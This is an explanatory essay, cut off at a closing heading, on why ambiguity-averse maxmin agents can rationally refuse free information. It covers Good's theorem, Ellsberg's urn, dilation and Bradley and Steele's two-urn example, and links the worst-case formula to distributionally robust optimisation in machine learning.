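# When ambiguity-averse agents refuse free information, and what this means for robust learners

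## What does it mean to say that free information cannot hurt?

In decision theory, the value of information is the value of choosing after receiving it, minus the value of choosing without it. Information is free when it costs nothing and changes neither the available options nor the value of their outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. For this agent, under fairly mild conditions, free information never has negative value. Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967.

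The theorem covers agents who can put a probability on everything that matters to their choice, but often nobody can. Decision theorists call a situation ambiguous when the probabilities are unknown, so that several probability distributions remain possible. Someone who prefers options with known probabilities to options without them is ambiguity-averse. A common model assumes that such a person ranks each option by its worst case over the distributions that remain possible. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents of this kind. Some machine-learning methods use an objective with the same worst-case form.

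### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle about evidence from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who imagined someone about to bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins, given that the champion jockey will ride, differs from the probability given that fact and many others. If a probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both numbers are correct, and it is hard to explain why the bettor should want the better-informed one. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's practical reply, that a coherent agent expects to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before betting as by betting without it.

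Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts, A₁, A₂ and so on. Before choosing she may run a costless experiment, and exactly one of the results E₁, E₂ and so on will come up. Write EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the expected utility of act Aⱼ given result Eₖ. Good's theorem is the inequality

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)  ≥  maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side is the value of learning the result and then choosing. The right side is the value of choosing now, because an act's overall expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each result, weighted by the results' probabilities.

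The proof is easiest to see in a table with a row for each act and a column for each result. An agent who chooses now must keep one row whatever the result, so the most she can expect is the highest row average. An agent who learns the result first can pick the best entry in its column. In every column, that entry is at least as high as the entry in any row she might have fixed beforehand, so the average of the column maxima is at least the highest row average. The two are equal only when a single act is best in every column, in which case the result could not have changed her choice.

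Bradley and Steele give a simple example. Urn X contains ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white; declining the bet pays nothing.

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best entry in each column | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

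Without the information, the agent bets and expects 1. If she can first find out which urn the coin toss selected, she will bet when it is X and decline when it is Y. She then expects 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5 to her.

Less decisive evidence is worth less. In Bradley and Steele's variant, X holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y the reverse. The bet is then worth 2.2 given X and −0.2 given Y, so learning the urn raises her expectation only from 1 to 1.1. If the split is seven to three instead, the bet is worth 1.8 given X and 0.2 given Y, so she bets either way. Learning the urn still moves her probability for black from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3, but it is worth nothing, because she would have bet without it.

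All of these are expectations from before the evidence arrives. Good's claim is compatible with evidence being misleading, and with an agent's prospects falling from 1 to 0 when she learns that the marble comes from the all-white urn. As Neth puts it in *Rational Aversion to Information*, learning cannot make the agent *foreseeably* worse off.

The idea is older than Good's note. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, which stayed unpublished for decades. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who had read other work of Ramsey's in manuscript, published a closely related argument in 1931. Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), whose axioms became the standard basis for expected utility with subjective probabilities. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell asked more generally when one experiment is better than another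 for every expected-utility maximiser, whatever her prior and utilities. Good's result is the special case in which the other experiment reveals nothing.

### What the proof needs

The inequality is arithmetic, but whether its two sides describe the agent's prospects depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*.

The theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility as Savage's theory defines it. In that theory, acts, states of the world and consequences are separate, and the choice of an act has no bearing on which state obtains. Skyrms points out that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world.

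Getting the information must also leave the options and outcomes unchanged. Learning the ending of a crime novel before deciding whether to read it costs no money, but it spoils the novel, so the information is not free in the required sense. A test can also destroy the thing being tested. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up.

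Less obviously, Good's argument also requires the agent to be certain that she will conditionalise on what she learns and then choose the best act by her new probabilities. To conditionalise on evidence is to adopt one's old probabilities given that evidence as one's new probabilities. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects her captor to tamper with her brain so that she will update on the opposite of whatever she observes. She has good reason not to look. Much milder doubts can also give an agent reason to refuse information. Suppose the agent facing the all-black and all-white urns gives probability q to getting things backwards, declining on X and betting on Y, which would leave her with an average of −0.5. Learning is then worth 1.5 − 2q to her, which is less than the 1 she gets from betting blind if q exceeds a quarter.

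Neth builds on this to argue that an expected-utility maximiser can be rationally *required* to refuse free information if she doubts that she will conditionalise on it, even if she in fact always does. So refusing free information is not by itself a sign of ambiguity aversion, since an ordinary Bayesian who distrusts her future self may do the same.

Finally, the evidence has to form a partition: the possible results exclude one another and together cover every case, and the agent learns which one occurred and nothing else. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, doubts that real learning ever fits this description, because someone who learns a fact usually also learns that she has learned it. In one of his cases, the agent learns something from the act of looking itself. A reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she expected the agent to look out of the window to check for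 rain, which has nothing to do with the boxes, she put 1 dollar in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected him not to look, she put 2 dollars in the white box and nothing in the black. He thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he does not look, he takes the white box, with an expected payoff of 1 dollar. If he looks, he will infer that she predicted this and take the black box. Before he looks, the expected payoff of doing that is only 50 cents, so he does better not to look.

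The case is contrived, and it relies on causal decision theory, on which nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the boxes. Still, it is fair to say that Good's theorem holds for an idealized kind of learning, though the learning need not make any statement certain. An experience may only shift an agent's probabilities, as a glimpse of cloth by candlelight might. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds in such cases if the agent trusts the coming change, meaning that her probability for any claim, conditional on her ending up with particular new probabilities, equals the probability they give that claim. Her present probability is then the average of the ones she might come to have.

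### Ambiguity and the worst case

So far we have assumed that the agent has a single probability for each event. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people choose as if they had no such probabilities. The best-known one uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person must choose between winning 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning 100 dollars if it is black. She must then choose between winning 100 dollars if the ball is red or yellow and winning 100 dollars if it is black or yellow.

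The most common answers are red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second. No assignment of probabilities fits both. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable, while preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow implies that black is, since yellow adds the same amount to each side. The answers violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that a preference between two options not depend on a payoff they share. Some people stuck to these answers after seeing the conflict, and Savage's own choices violated his axioms when Ellsberg tried the problem on him. Ellsberg took this behaviour to be deliberate and orderly. He thought such people act as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst.

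The pattern makes sense once one writes down what the person knows.

| The bet pays 100 dollars on | Possible chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who looks only at the last column will choose red over black, and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this way of choosing into a general theory. Their decision maker has too little information to settle on one prior, so she keeps a whole set of priors C, also called a credal set: the probability distributions she treats as possible before she learns anything more. She values an option f at

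V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u is her utility and E_P the expectation under P, and she picks the option with the highest V. This is maxmin expected utility. Philosophers often call it gamma-maximin. If C contains one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on preferences, most of them standard except for how they treat mixtures. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lowest chance of winning of 0, so the maxmin agent is indifferent between them. If a fair coin decides which bet she holds, her chance of winning is half of 60/90, or 1/3, whatever the urn contains. She prefers this mixture to either bet, because an urn that is bad for one bet is good for the other. Expected utility theory rules out this preference, since its independence axiom requires that mixing two options with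 the same third option never changes which of them one prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept that requirement only for mixtures with a constant option, which pays the same in every state. They also added a condition called uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

The set C may describe the agent's own unsettled beliefs. Gilboa and Schmeidler also let it represent the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under that reading, their axioms support the minimax rule that Abraham Wald had proposed for statisticians who have no prior.

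The maxmin rule is severe. In *Aggregate then evaluate*, Van Oosten and Wang (2025) use a version of the urn with blue balls in place of black, in which a bet on blue pays 6 dollars and another option pays 1 dollar for certain. The urn has 61 possible compositions. If utility equals money, the bet on blue is worth more than 1 dollar under every composition with more than 15 blue balls, and 2 dollars if blue and yellow are equally common. A maxmin agent who treats all 61 compositions as possible still takes the 1 dollar, because the urn might hold no blue balls. Taking the minimum is only one way to combine the 61 values, and Van Oosten and Wang mention weighted averages and smoother forms of caution as alternatives. A maxmin agent's caution also depends heavily on which distributions she includes in the set.

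She also needs a way to learn. The usual proposal is prior-by-prior updating, which Bradley and Steele call generalised conditioning. On learning E, the agent conditions every distribution in her set on E and keeps all the results:

C after E = { P(· | E) : P in C and P(E) > 0 }

Suppose someone looks at the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn and truthfully reports that it is not yellow. If the urn holds b black balls, the probability of red becomes 30/(30 + b), which is 1 when there are no black balls and 1/3 when there are sixty. The agent began with a probability of exactly 1/3 for red and now has a range from 1/3 to 1. A Bayesian with a prior over the compositions would also have shifted her weight towards urns with many black balls, since those make "not yellow" more likely. Prior-by-prior updating discards only the distributions that gave the evidence zero probability and does not reweight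 the rest.

### The same formula in machine learning

Engineers arrived at the worst-case formula with a different worry. A decision tuned to one estimated distribution tends to exploit the errors in the estimate, which in machine learning goes by the name of overfitting. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against this by looking for the decision with the best worst-case result over a set of distributions, the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the problem as minimising the largest expected loss. With reward in place of loss, it reads

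max over x of  min over P in 𝒫 of  E_P[reward(x, Z)]

Here x is the decision, such as a model's parameters, Z is the uncertain data, and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set. A typical choice for 𝒫 is every distribution within some distance of the training data. If that distance is zero, the problem reduces to ordinary training. If we replace x with acts, Z with states, reward with utility and 𝒫 with the set of priors, the problem becomes maxmin expected utility. Kuhn and colleagues name Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory among the foundations of the field, and *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) treats the robust objective as another way to represent ambiguity and a response to it.

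A model trained this way is not necessarily ambiguity-averse, because the same formula also arises where ambiguity plays no part. Kuhn and colleagues report that coherent risk measures, a large class from finance, can be written as a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions. An investor who is sure of her probabilities but gives extra weight to losses may therefore be maximising the same expression. Several popular regularisers, the penalties that engineers add in training to keep a model from fitting noise, also have a worst-case interpretation, and an engineer may use one without having any view about ambiguity.

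In the robust objective, the training procedure rather than the trained model chooses x, and it does so once, before the uncertainty resolves. The objective doesn't describe choices the trained model will face later, such as whether to look at another piece of evidence before it acts. Evidence that the model is ambiguity-averse would have to come from its own choices, in something like Ellsberg's pairs of bets.

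## How can an agent that dislikes ambiguity come to prefer not knowing?

Bradley and Steele take the two-urn bet that illustrated Good's theorem and change only what the agent knows about the urns. Each urn still holds ten marbles, and there are still ten black and ten white marbles in all, but the agent no longer knows how they are split. Urn X might hold anywhere from none to all ten of the black marbles, and urn Y holds the rest. As before, a fair coin picks the urn, a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, and declining pays nothing. Before the agent decides whether to bet, someone offers to tell her which urn the coin picked.

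If she turns the offer down, her ignorance of the split does not matter. If θ is the share of black marbles in X, the share in Y is 1 − θ, and the chance of black is ½θ + ½(1 − θ), which is ½ for every θ. The bet is therefore worth 1 under every prior in her set, and she takes it.

Suppose she accepts the offer and hears that the urn is X. The chance of black is now θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth 4θ − 1, which could be anything from −1 to 3. A maxmin agent compares the worst case, −1, with the 0 she gets for declining, and declines. If she hears that the urn is Y, the bet is worth 3 − 4θ, which has the same range, so she declines again. She can work this out before she answers the offer. If she doesn't find out which urn it is, she keeps a bet worth 1 instead of ending up with 0, so she will pay any amount below 1 not to know.

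### Three values for the same piece of information

How much the coin's result is worth depends on who is asking.

| Who is choosing | Without the information | With it | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser with one prior from the set | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Maxmin agent who can commit herself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maxmin agent who cannot | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Good's theorem applies to an agent with a single prior. As with the known urns, the information is worth nothing to her if she would bet whatever she learned, and up to 0.5 if she is sure the split is lopsided. Its value is not negative under any prior in the set.

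Commitment is the ability to fix in advance what one will do after each possible piece of evidence. A maxmin agent with commitment can rank whole plans by their worst case.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whichever urn it is | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only if it is X | 2θ − ½ | −½ |
| Bet only if it is Y | 1½ − 2θ | −½ |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

She picks "bet whichever urn it is", which she could have done without the information. Randomising between plans does not help. If each urn holds five black marbles, the bet is worth 1 on either urn, so no plan, randomised or not, has an expected payoff above 1, and none can have a worst case above 1. The information is worth 0 to her. It could never be worth less than 0 to an agent who can commit to a plan, because she can always choose a plan that ignores it.

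If the agent can't commit in advance, she has to predict what she will do later and take it as given. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. She foresees that she will decline after either X or Y, so the information is worth 0 − 1 = −1.

The sophisticated agent's foresight lets her anticipate the loss but does not cause it, since a naive agent loses just as much. The naive agent plans to bet regardless of what she hears, so she sees no harm in listening and would not pay to avoid the information. Once she hears it, she no longer wants to bet, and she loses the bet worth 1.

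### How the information destroys a hedge

Neither the marbles nor the payoffs have changed between the moment when betting looked best and the moment when the agent declines. The coin's result does not even tell her anything about the split. What changes is the prior that she is guarding against. Once she hears "X", the worst possibility is that all the black marbles are in Y (θ = 0). Once she hears "Y", the worst possibility is that they are all in X (θ = 1). These cannot both be true. Before the news, she has to judge the bet by one value of θ at a time, and any value that makes it bad on one urn makes it good on the other:

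min over θ of [ ½(4θ − 1) + ½(3 − 4θ) ] = 1

½ · min over θ of (4θ − 1) + ½ · min over θ of (3 − 4θ) = −1

An average of worst cases is never higher than the worst case of the average, because each term can have a different worst θ. Good's theorem relies on the matching fact that an average of maxima is never lower than the maximum of the average, which favours the agent. Both effects apply to a maxmin agent without commitment. Information lets her fit her act to the result, but the worst-case θ can also vary with the result, and either effect can be larger. Suppose she knows that X holds at least eight black marbles. She will then bet on X and decline on Y, with a worst case of 1.1, so the information is worth 0.1 even to her.

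Before she hears the news, her bet is a hedge. The coin decides whether she bets on a marble from X or on one from Y, with equal chances. Each bet is ambiguous on its own, but the coin flip between them pays the same on average however the marbles are split. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent liked to let a coin choose between black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn for the same reason. If she learns how the coin fell, she is left with one ambiguous bet and nothing to offset it.

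In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain the shift by imagining an opposing bookie who picks the distribution the agent will face. In one game, the bookie picks before anyone makes the observation, and in the other, he picks after seeing it. Worst-case reasoning is an equilibrium strategy in both games, but it is always right to condition every prior on the observation and then guard against the worst of the resulting distributions only in the second game.

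In the urn problem, a bookie who has to fill the urns before the coin toss cannot bring the value of always betting below 1, because whatever he takes from X he must put in Y. If he could fill them after the toss, he would put all the white marbles in the urn that the coin picked, and the agent would be right to decline. Once she knows the urn, a maxmin agent who updates prior by prior therefore behaves as if someone had arranged the marbles after seeing the coin, although nobody did in Bradley and Steele's story. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the right decision depends on which game the agent is playing, and that she has to ask what her adversary knows. The question does not arise for an agent with a single prior, because the bookie has only one distribution to pick.

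The harm also depends on how wide the set of priors is. Information hurts only when it lowers the worst case enough to change the agent's decision, so the harm appears abruptly as the set widens. Suppose she knows that each urn holds at least three black marbles. Hearing which urn it is still spreads the probability of black from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.3 to 0.7, but the bet is worth at least 0.2 throughout that range. She bets anyway, and the information is worth 0. If she knows only that each urn holds at least two, the worst case falls to −0.2. She then declines the bet on both urns, and the information is worth −1.

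### Why she cannot just ignore the news

Bradley and Steele remark that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. In the urn problem, ignoring the news would mean hearing "X" and still betting. But after hearing "X", the agent thinks betting is the worse option, because its lowest expected payoff is −1 and declining gives her 0 for sure. If she bets anyway because that was the plan, she is no longer applying the maxmin rule to her current beliefs. She would have to commit to the plan in advance. She lacks that commitment, and one could say that paying to avoid the news is a substitute for it.

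She could also ignore the news and keep assigning black a probability of 0.5 after she hears which urn it is. This would mean giving up prior-by-prior updating. Giving it up is one possible remedy, but an agent who uses that rule cannot switch it off when she dislikes the result.

An agent is dynamically consistent if she is willing, when the time comes, to carry out the plan that seemed best at the start. The maxmin agent with the urns is not. Bradley and Steele compare her to Odysseus, who wants to hear the sirens and stay on his ship, but knows that their song will make him jump overboard, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Like Odysseus, she treats her later self as someone whose behaviour she can predict but not control. The comparison explains less well why she would abandon her plan, because the song drives Odysseus mad, whereas she expects to remain sane, keep the same utilities,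 and process the evidence exactly as she thinks she should. The Bayesians in Skyrms's and Neth's cases turned down information because they doubted that they would update properly, but the maxmin agent turns it down without any such doubt.

Bradley and Steele illustrate the conflict by treating the agent as a committee. Each member holds one prior from the set, all want the same payoffs, and the committee values an option at the lowest expected payoff any member assigns to it. One member, Mrs Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in X, while another, Mr White, is sure that they are all in Y.

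Every member of the committee is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so Good's theorem applies to each. Mrs Black would like to learn which urn it is, because she would then bet on X and decline on Y, for an expected 1.5. Mr White would also like to learn it, because he would do the opposite and expect the same. Members with less extreme views think the information is worth a little or nothing, and nobody thinks it is harmful in itself. The committee may still have a reason to refuse it, even though no member deciding alone would.

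But no member can decide alone what the committee does with the evidence. If the urn turns out to be X, Mrs Black will want to bet, and Mr White will expect a loss of 1 and block it. If it is Y, she will block him. Everyone foresees that the committee will decline the bet either way, so everyone values learning at 0. They all agree that betting without the evidence is worth 1, so nobody objects to that. The committee therefore votes unanimously to pay to avoid the evidence. Its members agree in favour of the evidence only in the sense that each would want it if he or she were in charge afterwards.

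The committee illustrates how the maxmin rule affects her, though it may not be a good picture of one mind, since a single person has no colleagues to fear. After the news, she evaluates betting using whichever prior is most pessimistic about it, and that prior is at one end of the set after one piece of news and at the opposite end after the other. A committee with a more permissive rule, such as one that rules out an option only if all the members prefer some other option, would not have to decline the bet, and might not have to refuse the evidence either.

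### Dilation

Learning which urn the coin toss selected widens the probability of black from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever urn it is. Statisticians call this dilation. An event's probability dilates when, for every possible result of an observation, the range of probabilities after learning the result contains the range before and extends beyond it. Seidenfeld and Wasserman first treated dilation systematically in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

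Dilation requires that the probability become less precise whichever report the agent hears. The report that the ball from Ellsberg's urn was not yellow also made the probability of red less precise, but this was not dilation, because the report "yellow" would have made that probability exactly 0. The agent therefore could not have predicted that she would end up less certain, as she can with dilation.

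Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, illustrate dilation with two tosses of a fair coin. The second toss may depend on the first in any way, from always matching it to never matching it. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly ½. Afterwards, however the first toss lands, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. They also report that Seidenfeld and the philosopher Isaac Levi raised dilation with Good as an objection to his argument about the value of information. Good replied in a 1974 note, *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous*.

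Constantinos Goutis, a statistician who commented on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, explained why the agent has not lost knowledge by learning something, though it looks as if she has. She knew the probability of black precisely, but she never knew how the colour and the urn were related. Different joint distributions of the two gave the same 0.5 for black. Once she conditions on the urn, her probability of black depends on which joint distribution is right, and she was already vague about that. In their reply, Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed that conditioning reveals the indeterminacy rather than creating it.

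Dilation therefore requires a set of priors that leaves open whether the evidence raises or lowers the probability of the event. In the urn problem, X is the urn with more black marbles on some priors (θ above ½) and Y is on others, so hearing "X" raises the probability of black on some and lowers it on others. At θ = ½, which lies between them, the colour and the urn are independent. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that dilation requires the set to include or straddle such a point of independence. For a set spanned by two priors with opposite directions of dependence, they find that dilation occurs if the uncertainty about the dependence is large relative to the uncertainty about the event. If the dependence has the same direction on all the priors, dilation does not occur. For example, if an agent knows that X holds at least eight black marbles, its probability of black moves to between 0.8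 and 1 on hearing "X" and to at most 0.2 on hearing "Y", so it is better informed either way.

Events of this kind are easy to construct. Suppose an agent can only place the probability of an event E between 0.4 and 0.7. Toss a fair coin independent of E, and let F be the event that the coin shows heads and E happens, or shows tails and E does not. The probability of F is exactly ½ whatever the probability of E, because the coin is fair and independent of E. Once she sees the coin, her probability for F widens to between 0.4 and 0.7 if it shows heads, or between 0.3 and 0.6 if it shows tails. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, with a second, suitably biased coin, a dilating event can be constructed from any event with an imprecise probability strictly between 0 and 1. An agent who accepts that fair coins exist and wants never to face dilation therefore has to give up imprecise probabilities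 altogether.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects events that anyone cares about. Ordinary statistical data seem to cause less of it than observations that rule possibilities in or out completely. In one of their examples, an agent has fixed probabilities for a grid of intervals in which an unknown success rate might lie, and then sees a single trial. Only some of the intervals dilate, and those shrink to nothing as the grid becomes finer. They did know of practical cases. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann had encountered dilation while designing an expert system, and recommended not collecting the information that caused it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advised statisticians who work with sets of priors not to worry about dilation for the moment, but not to dismiss it either.

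### Earlier demonstrations

Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004) showed before Bradley and Steele did that an agent with a set of priors may pay to avoid evidence. Its approach was more practical. A doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows how common each disease is among patients like this one. She then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may well be more common in some neighbourhoods, but she has no idea which, or by how much. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern set out to show that this is often sensible.

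They assume that the doctor's set contains every joint distribution of disease and address that fits the known disease rates, and that her losses depend only on the disease and the treatment. They prove that the rule "give the treatment that is best on the known rates, whatever the address" has the lowest possible worst-case loss. The rule ignores the address, so its expected loss is the same under every distribution in the set. The set includes the distribution under which address and disease are independent. No rule can do better under that distribution, so no rule can have a lower worst-case loss.

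This is the two-urn result for a doctor who can commit herself. If she instead updates prior by prior, she does much worse. Suppose that one such patient in a hundred has tuberculosis, and that the two mistakes are equally bad. Without the address, she treats for flu and is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If she learns the address, whatever it is, she thinks the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1. Either treatment might then be certain to be wrong, and she has no safe option like the one in the urn problem, so she gets the best worst case by tossing a coin between the treatments, which makes her wrong half the time.

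The example is more extreme than most real cases would be, because the doctor does not know what share of patients live in each neighbourhood. If she knew that a tenth of them came from this one, the chance of tuberculosis there could be at most 10 per cent, since otherwise the neighbourhood would have more cases than the whole patient population. She would still treat for flu, so learning the address would do no harm. Even a little knowledge of how common each observation is can keep dilation from changing a decision.

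Grünwald and Halpern credit Seidenfeld with a closely related finding. Seidenfeld compared an agent who evaluates whole plans by their worst case with one who works out the worst case again after each observation, and noted that the second would pay a small amount not to be told the observation. He thought this counted against worst-case reasoning. Grünwald and Halpern thought it counted only against working out the worst case again after each observation, and considered it reasonable either to ignore the observation or to choose a whole plan in advance.

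In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld made the point with a sequential problem, in which the agent first decides whether to learn and then decides what to do. Bradley and Steele note that one of the paper's problems is close to their own. The sequential form matters because it turns a disagreement between two ways of calculating a worst case into an actual choice with consequences for the agent. Kadane and his co-authors also compared how different rules for sets of probabilities handle such choices, and considered people who value their ignorance for its own sake, like the reader of a crime novel. The agent with the urns, by contrast, would be glad to know which urn it is if she could trust herself to bet.

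A maxmin agent may want to see an observation even when she knows nothing about how it relates to the event she is predicting. Grünwald and Halpern describe a problem in which the agent sees one digit and has to guess whether another is 0 or 1, with no idea how the two are related. A wrong guess carries a loss of 1 if the digits match and 2 if they differ. Suppose the unknown digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If she guesses without looking, her worst-case expected loss is 1, because the digits might always differ. If she looks, her best plan is to guess the digit she saw with probability 1/3 and the other one with probability 2/3, which has an expected loss of 2/3 however the digits are related. This time she is also willing to carry out the plan once she has seen the digit. Looking reduces her worst-case expected loss by 1/3 because, although she still learns nothing definite about the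 unknown digit, she learns which wrong guess would carry the larger loss.

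## Which kinds of information can have negative value, and for which agents?

Other agents besides the maxmin agent with the two urns would turn down free information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates the independence axiom will refuse free information in some situation, even if she knows every probability involved.

Someone might prefer 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The economist Maurice Allais made such preferences famous. They violate independence, because the second pair is the first pair with a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing mixed into each option. Suppose she is choosing from the second pair, and the draw has two steps. She has a 25 per cent chance of surviving the first step, and if she survives, she gets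 whichever option from the first pair she has picked. Before she picks, someone offers to tell her whether she has survived.

If she accepts the information and hears good news, she will take the certain 3,000. Accepting therefore gives her a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 overall. She prefers the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 that she can choose without the information, so she refuses it. Wakker shows that one can turn any violation of independence into an offer like this. Given some standard conditions, such as transitive preferences, only an expected-utility maximiser welcomes free information in every situation.

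When the probabilities are unknown, Savage's sure-thing principle takes the place of independence. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in unknown proportion, gives an example of information with negative value. A maxmin agent prefers the bet on black-or-yellow to the bet on red-or-yellow. Suppose she can find out whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black, and she will choose red because there may be no black balls. The information therefore leaves her with the red-or-yellow bet, which she had rejected, and lowers her worst-case chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3.

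Wakker's result shows that such offers exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the agent cannot commit to a choice in advance, and that after the news she considers only what can still happen, which decision theorists call consequentialism. Mark Machina, an economist who defended alternatives to expected utility, replied that an agent who gives up consequentialism never has to refuse such an offer. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that Wakker's set-up also treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities. An agent who cares about the steps themselves may value information differently.

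### Information that settles everything

*The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Schlee, 1991) keeps consequentialism and shows that Wakker's result does not hold when the information is perfect, meaning that it settles every fact on which the payoff depends. An agent who learns the state before she chooses can pick the best option for that state, so her outcome in every state is at least as good as it would have been without the information. She will therefore value the information at zero or more if she obeys weak dominance, which says that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Schlee also proves the converse, that an agent who violates weak dominance will sometimes refuse even perfect information.

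Weak dominance is a much weaker requirement than independence, and the maxmin rule satisfies it, as do many other departures from expected utility. Schlee (1990), in *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory*, had already found the same pattern in a theory that distorts known probabilities. In that theory, perfect information never has negative value, but imperfect information may.

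In Ellsberg's urn, the value of information depends heavily on exactly what the agent learns. She is still choosing between the bets on black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, and she cannot commit herself in advance.

| What she learns before choosing | Worst-case chance of winning | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | – |
| Whether the ball is yellow | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| The colour of the ball | 1 | 1/3 |
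| How many balls are black | 2/3 | 0 |
| How many are black, and whether the ball is yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The information in the last two rows is safe, although neither piece tells her whether she wins. If she knows how many balls are black, she faces ordinary risk, and Good's theorem applies to her from then on. Under each composition she does at least as well as she would have without knowing it, so her worst-case payoff cannot fall. This is Schlee's argument again, with probability distributions in place of states. The news "not yellow" therefore harms only an agent who doesn't know the composition, because one who does will choose correctly between red and black when she hears it.

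### When removing ambiguity is worth more to those who dislike it

Information that reveals the correct probabilities can be worth more to an ambiguity-averse agent than to a neutral one. Arthur Snow studied this in *Ambiguity and the Value of Information* (2010), using a gentler model than maxmin. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, the agent puts a weight μ(θ) on each distribution θ that might be correct. She values an option f at

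V(f) = Σ_θ μ(θ) · φ(E_θ[u(f)])

If φ is a straight line, she maximizes ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes options whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. As φ becomes more concave, she gets closer to following the maxmin rule.

For example, suppose the urn contains either 20 or 40 black balls, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. She can take a bet that pays 100 dollars if the ball drawn is black, or a ticket with a known 30 per cent chance of paying 100 dollars. The table gives the sure amount she finds as good as each option, assuming her utility is equal to money.

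| Agent | Without the information | If she can first learn the number of black balls | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (φ linear) | 33.3 | 37.2 | 3.9 |
| Averse (φ logarithmic) | 31.4 | 36.5 | 5.1 |
| Maxmin | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Without the information, both the neutral and the averse agent bet on black, which is worth 22 or 44 dollars depending on the urn. The information lets them switch to the ticket when black is worth only 22. This raises the average payoff for both and narrows the spread, which only the averse agent cares about. The maxmin agent would take the ticket without the information, and she would still take it after the worst news she could get, that black is worth 22.

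The averse agent can also value the information less than the neutral agent does. If the alternative is a bet on red, which has a 1/3 chance of winning, the averse agent avoids the ambiguous bet from the start. The information is then worth about 5.2 dollars to her and 5.6 to the neutral agent. Disliking ambiguity therefore does not always make a person value its removal more, but she will never value it below zero.

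### Ranking whole plans in advance

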